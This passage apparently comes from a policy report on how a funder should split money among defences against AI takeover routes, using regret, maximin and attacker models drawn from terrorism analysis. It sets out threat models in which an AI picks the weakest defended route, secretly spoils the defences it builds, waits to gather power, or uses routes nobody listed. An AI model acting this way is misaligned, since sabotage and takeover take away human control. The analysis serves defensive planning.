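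In principle, the funder could treat each panel's answer as evidence and estimate how likely the panel would be to give that answer if each route were the true one. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* calls this the supra-Bayesian approach. But it requires knowing how each panel tends to err, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes Bayesian pooling as difficult to apply and, in general, computationally intractable.

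A cheaper test is to ask the panels about other things. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man asking two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether he is an extraterrestrial. If a professor's answer to the second question is absurd, the man should give less weight to that professor's answer to the first. A linear pool with fixed weights ignores that information. A funder could likewise include questions that will have answers within a year, such as how many firms will let software approve purchases without human review. Good short-term forecasts don't guarantee good long-term ones, as Sarma and colleagues point out, but the funder has reason to trust a panel less if it does badly on all the short-term questions.

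### Regret

The funder can also ask how much it would lose by backing the wrong panel. The regret of a plan is the residual risk it leaves minus the residual risk the best plan would have left, given which panel is right. If Panel B is right, Panel A's plan leaves a risk of 0.77 and Panel B's plan leaves 0.54, so the regret of Panel A's plan is 0.23.

| Plan | Spending on biology, cyber, capture | Risk if A is right | Risk if B is right | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right |
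|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A's plan | 5, 5, 0 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Panel B's plan | 1.1, 1.1, 7.8 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Linear pool | 3.2, 3.2, 3.6 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.35, 3.35, 3.3 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Equal thirds | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Safest worst case | 2, 2, 6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Minimax regret means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in a 1951 review of Abraham Wald's work on decisions under uncertainty. Here the minimax regret plan is almost exactly the linear pool's plan, which has a regret of about 0.07 either way. The match is partly luck, because with other numbers the pooled plan could have a much larger regret on one side, and the minimax regret plan would then divide the money differently to even out the two regrets.

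Compromising between the panels leads to much less regret than following the wrong one, because the first units spent on any route achieve the most. Panel A's plan gives capture nothing, so if Panel B is right, it misses the large reductions those first units would have achieved. Even a funder who ignores both panels and divides the budget into equal thirds does about as well as the pools. But the result of equal division depends heavily on how the routes are listed. If the list had only two entries, attack and capture, an equal split would give capture 5 units, and the regret if A is right would double to 0.12.

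Under minimax regret, adding an option that the funder would never choose can change its choice between the others, a weakness that the statistician Herman Chernoff raised in 1954. Suppose the funder must adopt one panel's plan whole. The worst regrets are 0.23 for Panel A's plan and 0.29 for Panel B's, so it adopts A's. Now someone suggests a third plan, which would leave a risk of only 0.44 if B is right but 0.90 if A is right. Both panels' plans now have 0.10 more regret if B is right, because the best achievable result there has improved. The worst regret of Panel A's plan rises to 0.33, while that of Panel B's plan stays at 0.29. The funder rejects the third plan, which has a worst regret of 0.52, but it now adopts B's plan instead of A's. A funder who uses the rule should therefore consider only plans that it could carry out.

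### Planning for the worst case

Maximin, the rule associated with Wald, ignores regret and chooses the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. For the two panels it spends 2, 2 and 6 units. This cuts the risk on each route to 0.55 of its undefended level, so the total is 0.55 whatever the true weights are. The rule's great attraction is that it needs no forecast.

The drawback of maximin is that it spends the most on the route that is hardest to defend. If k for capture is only 0.02, a funder who wants a guarantee that holds for any weights should spend 8.8 units on defences against capture and 0.6 on defences against each kind of attack. The guaranteed risk is then 0.84. If Panel A is right, the funder could have reduced the risk to 0.38 by spending everything on defences against attack.

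Considering only the two panels' views when finding the worst case doesn't help much. With k at 0.02, Panel B's view is the more pessimistic one under every sensible plan, so maximin produces Panel B's plan and Panel A's view has no effect. Maximin suits a funder who must avoid one particular outcome, or who faces an opponent that targets the weakest point. An uninformed funder facing a slow drift has no such opponent.

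### Testing a plan against many futures

In robust decision making, analysts start with a candidate plan and try to find the conditions under which it fails. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the approach for RAND in 2003, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts run the plan through many possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and run it again. They needn't agree on the probability of any future before they start.

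A very small version uses four futures, in which one panel or the other is right about likelihood and k for capture is either 0.1 or 0.02. The table gives each plan's regret in each future.

| Plan | A right, k = 0.1 | A right, k = 0.02 | B right, k = 0.1 | B right, k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A's plan (5, 5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Panel B's plan (1.1, 1.1, 7.8) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.05 |
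| Linear pool (3.2, 3.2, 3.6) | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Revised plan (3.5, 3.5, 3.0) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The pooled plan does worst when Panel A is right and money hardly helps against capture. Moving 0.6 units from capture to attack lowers its worst regret from 0.11 to 0.09. A better fix would be for the funder to pay first for research on remedies for capture and release the rest only if one of them works. Panel A's plan fails in only one of the four futures, where capture is both likely and treatable. Someone who thinks that future very unlikely can reasonably keep Panel A's plan.

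Sarma and colleagues make a related argument about AI timelines. They think governments should treat AI forecasts as a set of cases to prepare for, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how probable it is. They would give priority to investments that are useful on any timeline, such as the expertise to evaluate AI systems, and set triggers for revisiting the rest. Large language models drafted most of the report under human direction and fact-checking, and its advice here is general, with no worked case.

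The weakness of this approach is that its results depend on which futures the analyst tests. An analyst who tests only futures in which capture is hard to treat will find Panel A's plan perfectly robust. All four futures above also assume the exponential curve, so testing them would not reveal that a half-funded biological defence achieves almost nothing. A plan that is passable in every future may not be the best in any of them. The funder must also decide how bad a failure in an improbable future has to be to justify paying to avoid it, which requires some view of how improbable that future is.

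### When a panel exaggerates

A panel can also shift the result towards its own view by exaggerating its estimates. Suppose Panel B believes the figure for capture is 70 per cent but expects the funder to move only partway towards its estimate, so it announces 98 per cent for capture and 1 per cent for each kind of attack.

| Rule | Spending on capture when B is honest | Spending on capture when B exaggerates |
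|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.3 | 9.4 |
| Minimax regret | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Maximin | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The logarithmic pool is the most vulnerable, and it spends more on defending against capture than Panel B actually wants. A weight of zero would be worse, because multiplying by zero removes the route from the pool whatever the other panel thinks. Dietrich and List define the method only for opinions with no zeros. The linear pool limits the damage, because the pooled weight on capture could not go above 60 per cent even if Panel B claimed to be certain of it. The maximin plan doesn't change in this example, because it already protects every route equally.

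Extreme estimates can be sincere, and the 2021 survey received them for every scenario. They affect the pooled figure in the same way whether they are sincere or strategic. Forecasting tournaments discourage exaggeration by scoring people against what happens, but nobody can do that for a takeover. The funder can probably best protect itself by asking for written reasons, setting a minimum weight for every listed route (say 5 per cent), and checking how much the plan changes when each panel is left out in turn.

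### What it is worth to know who is right

Before choosing a compromise, the funder could spend part of its budget on finding out which panel is right. Suppose it thinks each panel is equally likely to be right. Under the linear pool's plan, the remaining risk is 0.445 or 0.604, depending on which panel is right, for an average of 0.525. If the funder learned the answer before allocating its budget, it could adopt the right panel's plan, and the remaining risk would be 0.379 or 0.537, an average of 0.458. Learning the answer would therefore reduce the average risk by about 0.067. Without it, the funder would need a budget of 12.3 units instead of 10 to reach 0.458. It should be willing to spend about 2 of its 10 units on a definite answer.

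No study will give a definite answer. One that picked the right panel three times out of four would be worth about 0.016, roughly a quarter as much as a definite answer and the same as a budget increase of about 5 per cent. A study is also worth less if the funder is already confident in one panel. At 90 per cent confidence in Panel A, even perfect knowledge is worth 0.023.

The funder can spend some of its money while it waits. Suppose it spends 5 units now according to the linear pool, which gives 2.2 to each kind of attack and 0.6 to capture, and spends the other 5 after learning the answer. Its average risk is 0.469, so it keeps about four fifths of the benefit of knowing in advance. This is a strong argument for spending in stages, provided the research is finished in time for the second stage.

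Learning how effective a defence is can be less valuable than learning how likely a route is. If the funder used the pooled weights and thought k for capture equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.02, finding out which would be worth about 0.017. Research that raises k, rather than measuring it, was worth much more in the earlier examples.

The survey proposed earlier would show whether real experts fall into two camps like these, but not which camp is right. To find that out, the funder needs evidence on questions where the panels' predictions differ, such as how often organisations take back decisions from AI, or whether models pursue goals of their own.

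AI companies are well placed to supply both kinds of evidence. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) ask companies to publish which research tasks they delegate to AI and how often humans review or intervene. The researchers also want laws requiring companies to report safety incidents, including those involving models that only their own staff use. Less frequent human intervention would not show that control had passed to AI, since people may step in less because the work has improved. A failed attempt to restore human review would be much stronger evidence, but the proposed disclosures don't specifically include such cases.

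### Measures that pay off anyway

Fist, Khan and their co-authors use a different rule for acting under uncertainty. They were responding to a letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" the automation of AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a companion article, they explain that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. They therefore look for measures that would be worth taking in any case, and set five criteria. A measure should

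1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

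They propose 23 measures that they believe meet all five. Two concern resilience, which they define as the ability to withstand and recover from major disruptions caused by AI. One is a cybersecurity package that includes a three-year programme in which AI finds and repairs flaws in open-source software. The other is a biosecurity package that includes screening of DNA orders, trials of air-cleaning technology and $80 million a year for a system that detects new pathogens early. They admit that in mid-2025 the measured help that AI gave novices in making biological weapons was not statistically significant, but recommend starting anyway because defences take time to build.

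Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly argue in *Radical Optionality* that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, and that governments should start with those. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 468* that the 23 measures would also give countries more options later.

The third criterion makes a measure "low-regret", a term with a narrower meaning here than in minimax regret. It covers the regret of having spent money on a danger that turned out to be small, but not the regret of having failed to defend against a different danger. Panel A's plan, which puts everything into biology and cybersecurity, could easily pass the third criterion and still have a regret of 0.23 if Panel B were right.

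The report also doesn't score its measures individually. It's easy to see how better detection of pathogens would be useful in a world without dangerous AI. The benefit is harder to see for a data centre built to let rival governments check what its chips are doing, though the authors argue that such checks would also help companies agree on other security measures. To apply the rule elsewhere, a reader would need to know how much benefit counts as clear.

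### Whether the rule favours pandemic and cyber defence

Vaccines, clean air and secure software are useful every year, with or without an attempted takeover. The effect on a budget is easiest to see by adding a term to the score:

score of route i = P · pᵢ · kᵢ · exp(−kᵢ · xᵢ) + sᵢ

P is the overall chance of a takeover attempt or drift. The new term, sᵢ, is the ordinary benefit from a unit of spending, measured as the reduction in the chance of takeover that the funder would value equally.

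Suppose P is 10 per cent. Without ordinary benefits, Panel B still spends 7.8 units on capture. Now suppose each unit spent on biological or cyber defence brings ordinary benefits worth as much as a cut of 0.3 percentage points in the chance of takeover, while work on capture brings none. Panel B's best spending on capture falls to 3.8 units, even though its view of the routes has not changed, and the chance of takeover rises from 5.4 per cent to 6.0 per cent. If P were 1 per cent, Panel B would spend nothing on capture, because the ordinary benefits would outweigh the cut in takeover risk from that spending.

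For a funder who cares about ordinary epidemics and ordinary crime, this is correct. In the example, the funder accepts 0.6 points more takeover risk and gets benefits that it values at 1.2 points. These benefits are also much more certain than anything else in the formula, since researchers can count infections and thefts. Buterin's remark that air filters help in a normal flu season is a good argument in this sense, including for a funder who doubts the whole idea of AI takeover.

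Favouring projects with ordinary benefits becomes a bias when the funder's purpose is to prevent takeover, or when the funder credits itself with benefits that others would have paid for anyway. If hospitals, banks or governments would have funded a project without the grant, the grant adds no ordinary benefit, and the route the project defends against was probably already better defended. The project's ordinary uses are then a reason to look for a different project that nobody else will fund.

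A second source of bias is the assumption that work on capture has no ordinary benefits. A right to appeal against automated decisions would help people refused a loan by mistake. Records of which decisions software makes would help auditors find errors and fraud. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments need to build unemployment insurance and retraining capacity before AI displaces workers on a large scale, which would also help people who lose their jobs for other reasons. Such measures could meet the third criterion. It is less clear how much they would do to stop control passing to AI systems. An appeal to a human official, for example, does little if the official always defers to the software.

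The 23 recommendations in the Institute for Progress report suggest that the bias comes less from the third criterion than from the report's scope. The report defines serious risks as acute threats to national security or public safety, and gives cyber and biological attacks as examples. Gradual capture is hardly acute, so the definition excludes most of it before any criterion applies. The report does list concentration of power among its three main risks, alongside loss of control and abilities that favour attackers. But its resilience measures cover only cyber and biological threats, though it says the list is far from complete and refers to other critical areas. Publishing what companies delegate to AI and protecting whistleblowers would help somewhat against concentrated power.

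Two of the other criteria cause more difficulty for anyone worried about drift. The first limits measures to the development of AI, but drift happens largely through its use, as firms and governments hand over decisions to existing systems. The second favours a faster spread of AI through the economy. If Panel B is right and its main fear is drift, a policy that speeds up adoption might bring the danger closer, and it would be a high-regret policy by the standard of the first table. The paper argues that wider access would reduce concentration of power by narrowing the gap in capability between a leading company and everyone else. That helps to stop one group of humans from gaining control, but it offers little protection if the many firms that adopt AI all come to depend on it.

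## Allocating against an attacker that can switch routes

The calculations so far have treated the likelihood weights as fixed, so spending on cyber defence made a cyberattack less likely to succeed but did not change how likely an AI was to try one. Fixed weights are reasonable for earthquakes, because defences don't affect where they strike. But an AI seeking control could study the defences and choose the most weakly defended route.

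The pooled plan from the last section gives 3.2 units to each kind of attack and 3.6 to capture. Each kind of attack then succeeds 38 per cent of the time, and capture 70 per cent. Using the pooled weights, the funder would estimate the remaining risk at 0.52. But an AI that always took the easiest route would choose capture, making the risk 0.70. The table makes the same comparison for other plans. It assumes that an AI plans every capture, leaving drift until later.

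| Plan | Spending on biology, cyber, capture | Chance that either kind of attack succeeds | Chance that capture succeeds | Risk if the AI takes the easiest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A's plan | 5, 5, 0 | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| Panel B's plan | 1.1, 1.1, 7.8 | 72% | 46% | 72% |
| Linear pool | 3.2, 3.2, 3.6 | 38% | 70% | 70% |
| Equal thirds | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| Equal hardness | 2, 2, 6 | 55% | 55% | 55% |

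Panel A's plan is best if its weights are right, but it is useless against an AI that can switch routes, because it leaves one route open.

### What terrorism analysts learned

Governments faced the same problem after September 2001, when they had to divide money among possible terrorist targets. Researchers have found that as governments protected official and military sites better, terrorists attacked businesses and private individuals more often.

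In 2008 the National Research Council reviewed a computer model that the Department of Homeland Security had built to rank the risks from 28 biological agents. Experts supplied the probabilities of the terrorists' decisions, much as a panel might supply likelihood weights. The reviewers objected that such a probability should be "an output of analysis, not an input", because terrorists watch American defences and adjust to any visible weakness. They advised against basing decisions on the model for this reason and because they found mathematical errors and needless complexity. An appendix in the National Academies edition of the review discusses defences too large to hide. Many d/acc projects publish their designs, so an AI would find out about them even more easily.

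This report's formula for residual risk resembles one that American agencies used for terrorism, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The likelihood weight is the threat, the chance that the route succeeds is the vulnerability, and the consequence is the same for every route. Cox (2008) points out in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the product ignores correlations between its factors. Suppose a power grid is weak half the time, when an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and strong the other half, when an attack succeeds 10 per cent of the time. An attacker who can tell the difference strikes only when the grid is weak. Multiplying the average threat of 50 per cent by the average vulnerability of 50 per cent gives a risk of 25 per cent, but the true risk is 45 per cent.

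Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that patient attackers succeed more often because they hold out for better odds. An AI that can wait would have the same advantage. Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell and colleagues, who had argued that estimating the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating the probability of a natural disaster or an engineering failure. They show that publishing a ranking of attacks can make it wrong. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker deliberately picks the third, the two attacks ranked most likely will never happen.

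Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, because an attacker may learn things the defender does not know. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, it will switch to A in the 40 per cent of cases where B would fail. Defending against both then saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B. If the attacker's research could not change its choice, it would choose B, and defending only against B would be better.

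### Making every route equally hard

Cox recommends models in which the defender first predicts the attacker's best response to each possible plan and then chooses a plan with that response in mind. In the running example, the AI's best response is always the route most likely to succeed, so the residual risk is

R = the largest of the values exp(−kᵢ · xᵢ)

If one route is easier than the others, the funder can lower R by moving a little money to it from a harder one. This stops working when all the routes are equally hard, which means that kᵢ · xᵢ is the same for every route. Call that common value c. Each route then needs c/kᵢ units, and the whole budget B must cover them all, so

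c = B / Σ(1/kᵢ)

With k at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum of 1/kᵢ is 16.7, so a budget of 10 gives c = 0.6. This is the maximin plan from the last section, which spends 2, 2 and 6 and leaves a 55 per cent chance of success on each route. Panels A and B can agree on it without settling which route is likely.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. A sea wall protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch, so raising the rest does nothing. The value of other funders' spending also changes. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that they have already spent 8 units on each kind of attack and nothing on capture. Under the equal-hardness rule, the funder should put all 10 of its units into capture. Even then, capture would be the easiest route, with a 37 per cent chance of success.

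Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found a similar contrast with a different calculation in *Nature plays with dice*. They assumed that each extra unit of money reduces the damage at a site by the same amount. The best policy against chance was to concentrate money on the sites where it achieves most, while the best policy against an opponent was to spread it to protect the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matched the common practice of sharing money out in proportion.

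The example assumes that every undefended route is certain to succeed, but an AI would find some routes less attractive from the start. If public resistance would stop half of all planned captures without the funder's help, making the routes equally hard takes only 3.2 units on capture and 3.4 on each kind of attack, and every route then succeeds 36 per cent of the time. Defences against a route that would be a poor choice for the AI even if undefended may not be worth buying.

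### Combining the rule with drift

Ordinary likelihood weights suit drift because no attacker chooses it. Firms and governments hand over decisions for their own reasons, and they would not do so more often because defences against another route, such as air filters, had improved. However, if a rule restricts automated decisions in one industry, companies may move the work to another.

Terrorism researchers have studied mixed dangers of this kind. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, considers public health, where disease can come from a deliberate attack or a natural outbreak. Zhuang and Bier (2007) model how to divide money between defences against terrorism and against natural disasters. They criticise the "all-hazards" approach, which seeks protection that works in every kind of emergency, for not explicitly considering how terrorists would respond.

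Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, combine the two kinds of danger in one formula, using the same exponential curve as this report. They give the attacker a probability q of being strategic. The expected loss is q times the loss at the worst target, plus (1 − q) times the likelihood-weighted sum over all targets. For takeover, q can be the chance that an AI chooses the route, with drift making up the rest:

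R = q · (highest chance of success among the chosen routes) + (1 − q) · (chance that drift succeeds)

The attacker can choose among biological attack, cyberattack and planned capture. If the funder keeps these three routes equally hard, they behave like a single route with a k of 1/16.7, or 0.06. This is far below the 0.3 for biology because every unit has to be shared among the three routes. If drift is a separate route with a k of 0.1, the funder can compare it with the combined route by score, as before.

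When the panels divided capture earlier, Panel A gave drift 2 per cent of the total weight and Panel B gave it 56 per cent. The linear pool gives it 29 per cent.

| | Weight on drift | Spending on biology, cyber, planned capture, drift | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 2% | 2.0, 2.0, 6.0, 0 | 0.56 |
| Panel B | 56% | 0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 8.4 | 0.64 |
| Linear pool | 29% | 1.7, 1.7, 5.2, 1.3 | 0.68 |

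The panels now need to agree only on how often a takeover would happen without anyone choosing it, and no longer on what a hostile AI would do. They still disagree about that frequency, and their budgets still differ widely.

The gap might close if the same money could protect against both planned capture and drift. A tested procedure for taking decisions back from software might do both, since it would work whether the AI had schemed for its position or people had handed it over. If a unit spent on such measures reduced both risks with a k of 0.1, both panels would choose 2, 2 and 6, each with a residual risk of 0.55. This result depends on invented numbers, and Panel B is close to the point where it would spend more against capture, but it is a good reason to look for measures that work against both risks.

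A hostile AI might fail to adapt, perhaps because it has only one route open. Using the pooled weights for all four routes, the funder would spend 4.1 on each kind of attack, 1.8 on drift and nothing on planned capture. With this plan, the risk is 0.56 if the AI chooses routes as the weights predict, but 0.95 if it adapts. The equal-hardness plan leaves a risk of 0.68 in both cases, so it is better if the AI is more than about 29 per cent likely to adapt.

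Shan and Zhuang found much the same in a more realistic setting. They divided a real 2004 budget of $675 million among 47 American urban areas, using estimates of the property damage that terrorism would cause in each. In their main calculations, planning for a strategic attacker was better whenever the chance of a non-strategic one was below 73 per cent. When they varied the budget, this threshold never fell below 58 per cent, though they acknowledge extreme cases where it falls below 50. They assumed that money was equally effective in every city, so their result doesn't cover a route that is much harder to defend than the others, as capture may be.

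### Buterin's case that defence can hold

In July 2025, Buterin and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed publicly about whether defences could stop a superintelligent AI. Buterin was responding to the race ending of AI 2027, in which an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027*, he does not dispute that such an AI might exist, but he objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors and air filters in buildings.

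He calls doom by biological weapon, hacking and persuasion each "far from a slam-dunk". A quiet plague would probably be detected if many places constantly sequenced the viruses around them. He is optimistic about removing software bugs from the systems that keep people alive, but expects less critical software to stay flawed. To counter persuasion, he wants a less centralised internet and personal AI loyal to its user, so that a person facing a brilliant persuader has help from an AI that is nearly as capable.

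These defences depend on one another. Buterin names three preconditions for the biological defences to protect more than a few enthusiasts:

1. Local authorities run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
2. Consensus-1 cannot hack every other country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
3. Consensus-1 does not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

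The second and third preconditions are two of the other routes on his list, so a funder who scored biological defence by itself would overrate it. Suppose each precondition has a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others. All three then hold 34 per cent of the time. If the biological defences cut the chance of a successful attack to 20 per cent when all three hold, and do nothing otherwise, the overall chance of a successful attack is 73 per cent. Perfecting the biological defences would lower it only to 66 per cent, but raising each precondition to 90 per cent would lower it to 42 per cent. Assuming independence probably understates the defender's chances, since an AI that could hack every city's defences could probably control much of the information as well. If the three preconditions always held or failed together, with a 70 per cent chance of holding, the overall chance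 of a successful attack would be 44 per cent.

Buterin thinks the first precondition may or may not be met, since governments might all come to depend on one supplier or might build local and open-source systems. The decentralization in d/acc is therefore part of the defence against biological attack, and a funder who pays only for filters and vaccines would leave that part out.

### Whether the AIs would build the defences badly

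Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on LessWrong and replied to it point by point. He accepts that a friendly rival AI could, with careful preparation, foil any particular strategy, such as bioweapons, but he doubts that such a rival would exist. He expects the leading companies to merge with competitors or drive them out of business. In the race ending, nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so politicians would have no trustworthy analyst to help them resist persuasion.

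In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that the best AIs would be building the defences. If one defence stood in the way of a takeover, they could fail to build it or build it badly. In the weakest-link calculation, with 2, 2 and 6 units spent, an AI that secretly spoiled only the cyber defences would face one route with a 100 per cent chance of success, and the 8 units spent on the others would be wasted.

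Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, replied that this would be risky for the AI. The company's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the omission would be evidence of bad intentions, and the staff could retrain the AI to stop holding back, which might even remove the bad intentions.

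Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. He argued that a company that wanted to avoid concentrating power would be building better ways to govern itself, but OpenAI can do little about this and cause little alarm, because people disagree about what it should be doing. An AI could likewise fund many showy defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison misjudged the balance of power. If all the staff wanted the defences, they would be more like a united government and public facing OpenAI than like a few campaigners. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different, but he had imagined a company where the leaders trusted the AI and only a few junior employees were worried. Davidson thought the company was unlikely to make the effort.

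Davidson's test could work, but it depends on powerful people distrusting the AI before it wins them over. It also covers only the defences that human experts can think of. A funder could pay experts to do their half of the comparison now and keep their list outside the AI companies.

Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how far behind the attacker defenders could afford to be. Kokotajlo thought that defenders with AIs six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected making an AI trustworthy to take longer than that. Davidson replied that factories and other infrastructure take years to build, so a takeover that needed them would leave defenders six months behind time to respond. He thought this made it much better to have even one company that solved alignment, and saw it as a reason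 not to merge all development into one project. His argument is stronger for a takeover by robots than for one by planned capture, which needs few new factories.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why no one had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He suggested that such a tool should have come first if defence naturally kept pace with harm. His question is a fair warning against assuming that defences appear unprompted, but d/acc exists because its supporters don't expect them to.

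### Deterrence by partial failure

Buterin claims only that a good chance of partial failure might deter the AI from a biological attack, not that people would win such a war cleanly. An AI that already has much to lose would need good odds to risk an attack.

Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and carrying on without attacking at w. It attacks only if its chance of success is above w. If w is 0.6, the pooled plan fails to deter it, because capture would succeed 70 per cent of the time. The equal-hardness plan does deter it, because no route offers more than a 55 per cent chance, and the risk from this AI drops to zero. The funder could deter this AI with 8.5 units, but would need about 27 if w were 0.2. Nobody knows what w would be, though it would be low for an AI that expected its developers to replace it next month.

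Information about defences can also deter an attacker. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker that can test both attacks in advance finds 28 per cent of the time that neither will work, and gives up. They suggest that defenders should sometimes reveal credible evidence about their defences. That would help only where the defences are strong, since an honest account of weak ones would show the AI which route to take.

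Deterrence has a further problem when the AI can gain power by waiting, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027 when it puts off a coup and gathers influence. Deterring such an AI from an open attack would only encourage planned capture. A high w is reassuring only if the AI's power is not growing in the meantime.

Kokotajlo also distinguishes between preventing a sudden, total victory and preventing the AI from winning a war. He concedes that events would probably be messier than in AI 2027, and he agrees that Buterin's preconditions might prevent the sudden victory. But even if France's power grid survived every hack, France would still have to defeat an army of robots built by both the American and Chinese economies. By the definition used here, a long war that the AI wins is still a takeover. Partial failure deters an AI only if it makes defeat likely or victory not worth the losses.

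People might raise w by offering the AI something. Finnveden argued that several hostile superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity and share what they gained. Davidson asked why none of them would side with humans instead, since one defector could expose the rest. Humans can offer payment through courts they intend to keep, while AIs plotting to break the law have less reason to believe one another's promises. If an AI valued extra resources less as it got more, a modest offer might be enough.

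Finnveden favours making such offers but does not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He put the chance that humans would make a large enough offer below a half, even assuming that such an offer would work. Davidson granted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent at making deals, while humans might not. Thane Ruthenis argued that people could not enforce or verify any agreement with a superintelligence, and that any tools it gave them for checking would contain hidden flaws. That objection is strongest for an AI far beyond human ability, so offers probably have the best chance before AIs reach that level.

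### Routes missing from the list

Demski's other objection was that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people could list. An equal-hardness plan has no answer to a route that nobody has thought of, because that route has no defences and an adaptive AI would take it. Let u be the chance that the AI has such a route and that it always works. With x units spread over the three chosen routes, the risk from a hostile AI is

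R = u + (1 − u) · exp(−0.06 · x)

With u at 20 per cent, 10 units reduce the risk from 1 to 0.64, but with u at 90 per cent they reduce it only to 0.95. The best split among the listed routes is 2, 2 and 6 in both cases, so u mainly affects whether these defences are worth buying.

The median respondent in the 2021 survey gave 20 per cent to "other", but that figure is not an estimate of u. It covers drift, war and anything else respondents had in mind, and it reflects what they expected to happen with the listed routes still open. An AI with an unlisted route might still prefer a listed one that was easy. As defences on the listed routes improve, it would have more reason to use the unlisted one, so the weight on "other" should rise with spending on those defences.

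Buterin's argument implies a fairly low u and a k well above zero for hacking, plague and persuasion, because he describes the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone as something people can raise or lower. Demski's view implies a u close to 1. Kokotajlo's view implies a lot of weight on planned capture, because he thinks the situation is already grim once the company and the government trust a deceptive AI. A funder persuaded by Demski should move money towards drift, since unlisted methods of attack do not make drift harder to prevent. With the pooled weights, the best spending on drift rises from 1.3 units when u is zero to 2.7 when u is 20 per cent and 5.7 when it is 50 per cent.

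The funder could also pay for protection that works against any route. Powell studied this option for terrorism, where border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations can protect every site at once. For takeover, it could mean making AIs trustworthy, detecting hostile ones early or slowing their development. A general measure can come first with a lower k if the AI adapts. If its k were 0.07, a funder using the pooled weights would still buy biological defence first, because biological defence has a starting score of 0.08. Against an AI that adapts, the defences for the chosen routes have a combined k of 0.06, so the general measure comes first. If u is 50 per cent, a general measure with a k of just over 0.03 would be enough.

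Buterin distrusts some general measures, such as central surveillance, because a powerful AI could take them over and use them to attack. A central defence is therefore another possible route to takeover, which the funder would also have to protect. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves. Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it works, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't feasibly give everyone body armour. He thinks the most powerful AIs at any given time must be trustworthy, even if weaker ones are not.

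Despite their differences, Buterin and Kokotajlo both think slower progress would give defences more time, and neither thinks building one dominant AI and hoping it is safe is the only way forward. Buterin supports a treaty regulating the most advanced hardware, and Kokotajlo wants international coordination to govern AI development. Either measure would work against attack and planned capture whatever method the AI chose, even one missing from the list.

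A funder can also look for routes that are missing from the list. The National Academies review recommends exercises in which a "red team" plays the terrorists and tries to win, which brings out moves that the defenders had not considered. A similar exercise could find some of the missing routes to AI takeover, though the red team would be thinking of what people could do rather than what a superintelligence could. Kokotajlo proposed a test that starts from the defences. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of AI 2027, showing in a few pages who builds the defences, when they build them and how they stop AIs that leaders already trust. He predicted that Buterin would run into difficulties, particularly because the tools for resisting persuasion might not be possible to build until 2028, when the leading AI could already be working against them.

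## Whether d/acc's effort matches the scores

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to show who would build the defences and when. Several organisations have published what they fund or hope to fund, and a funder can compare these choices with the routes to takeover.

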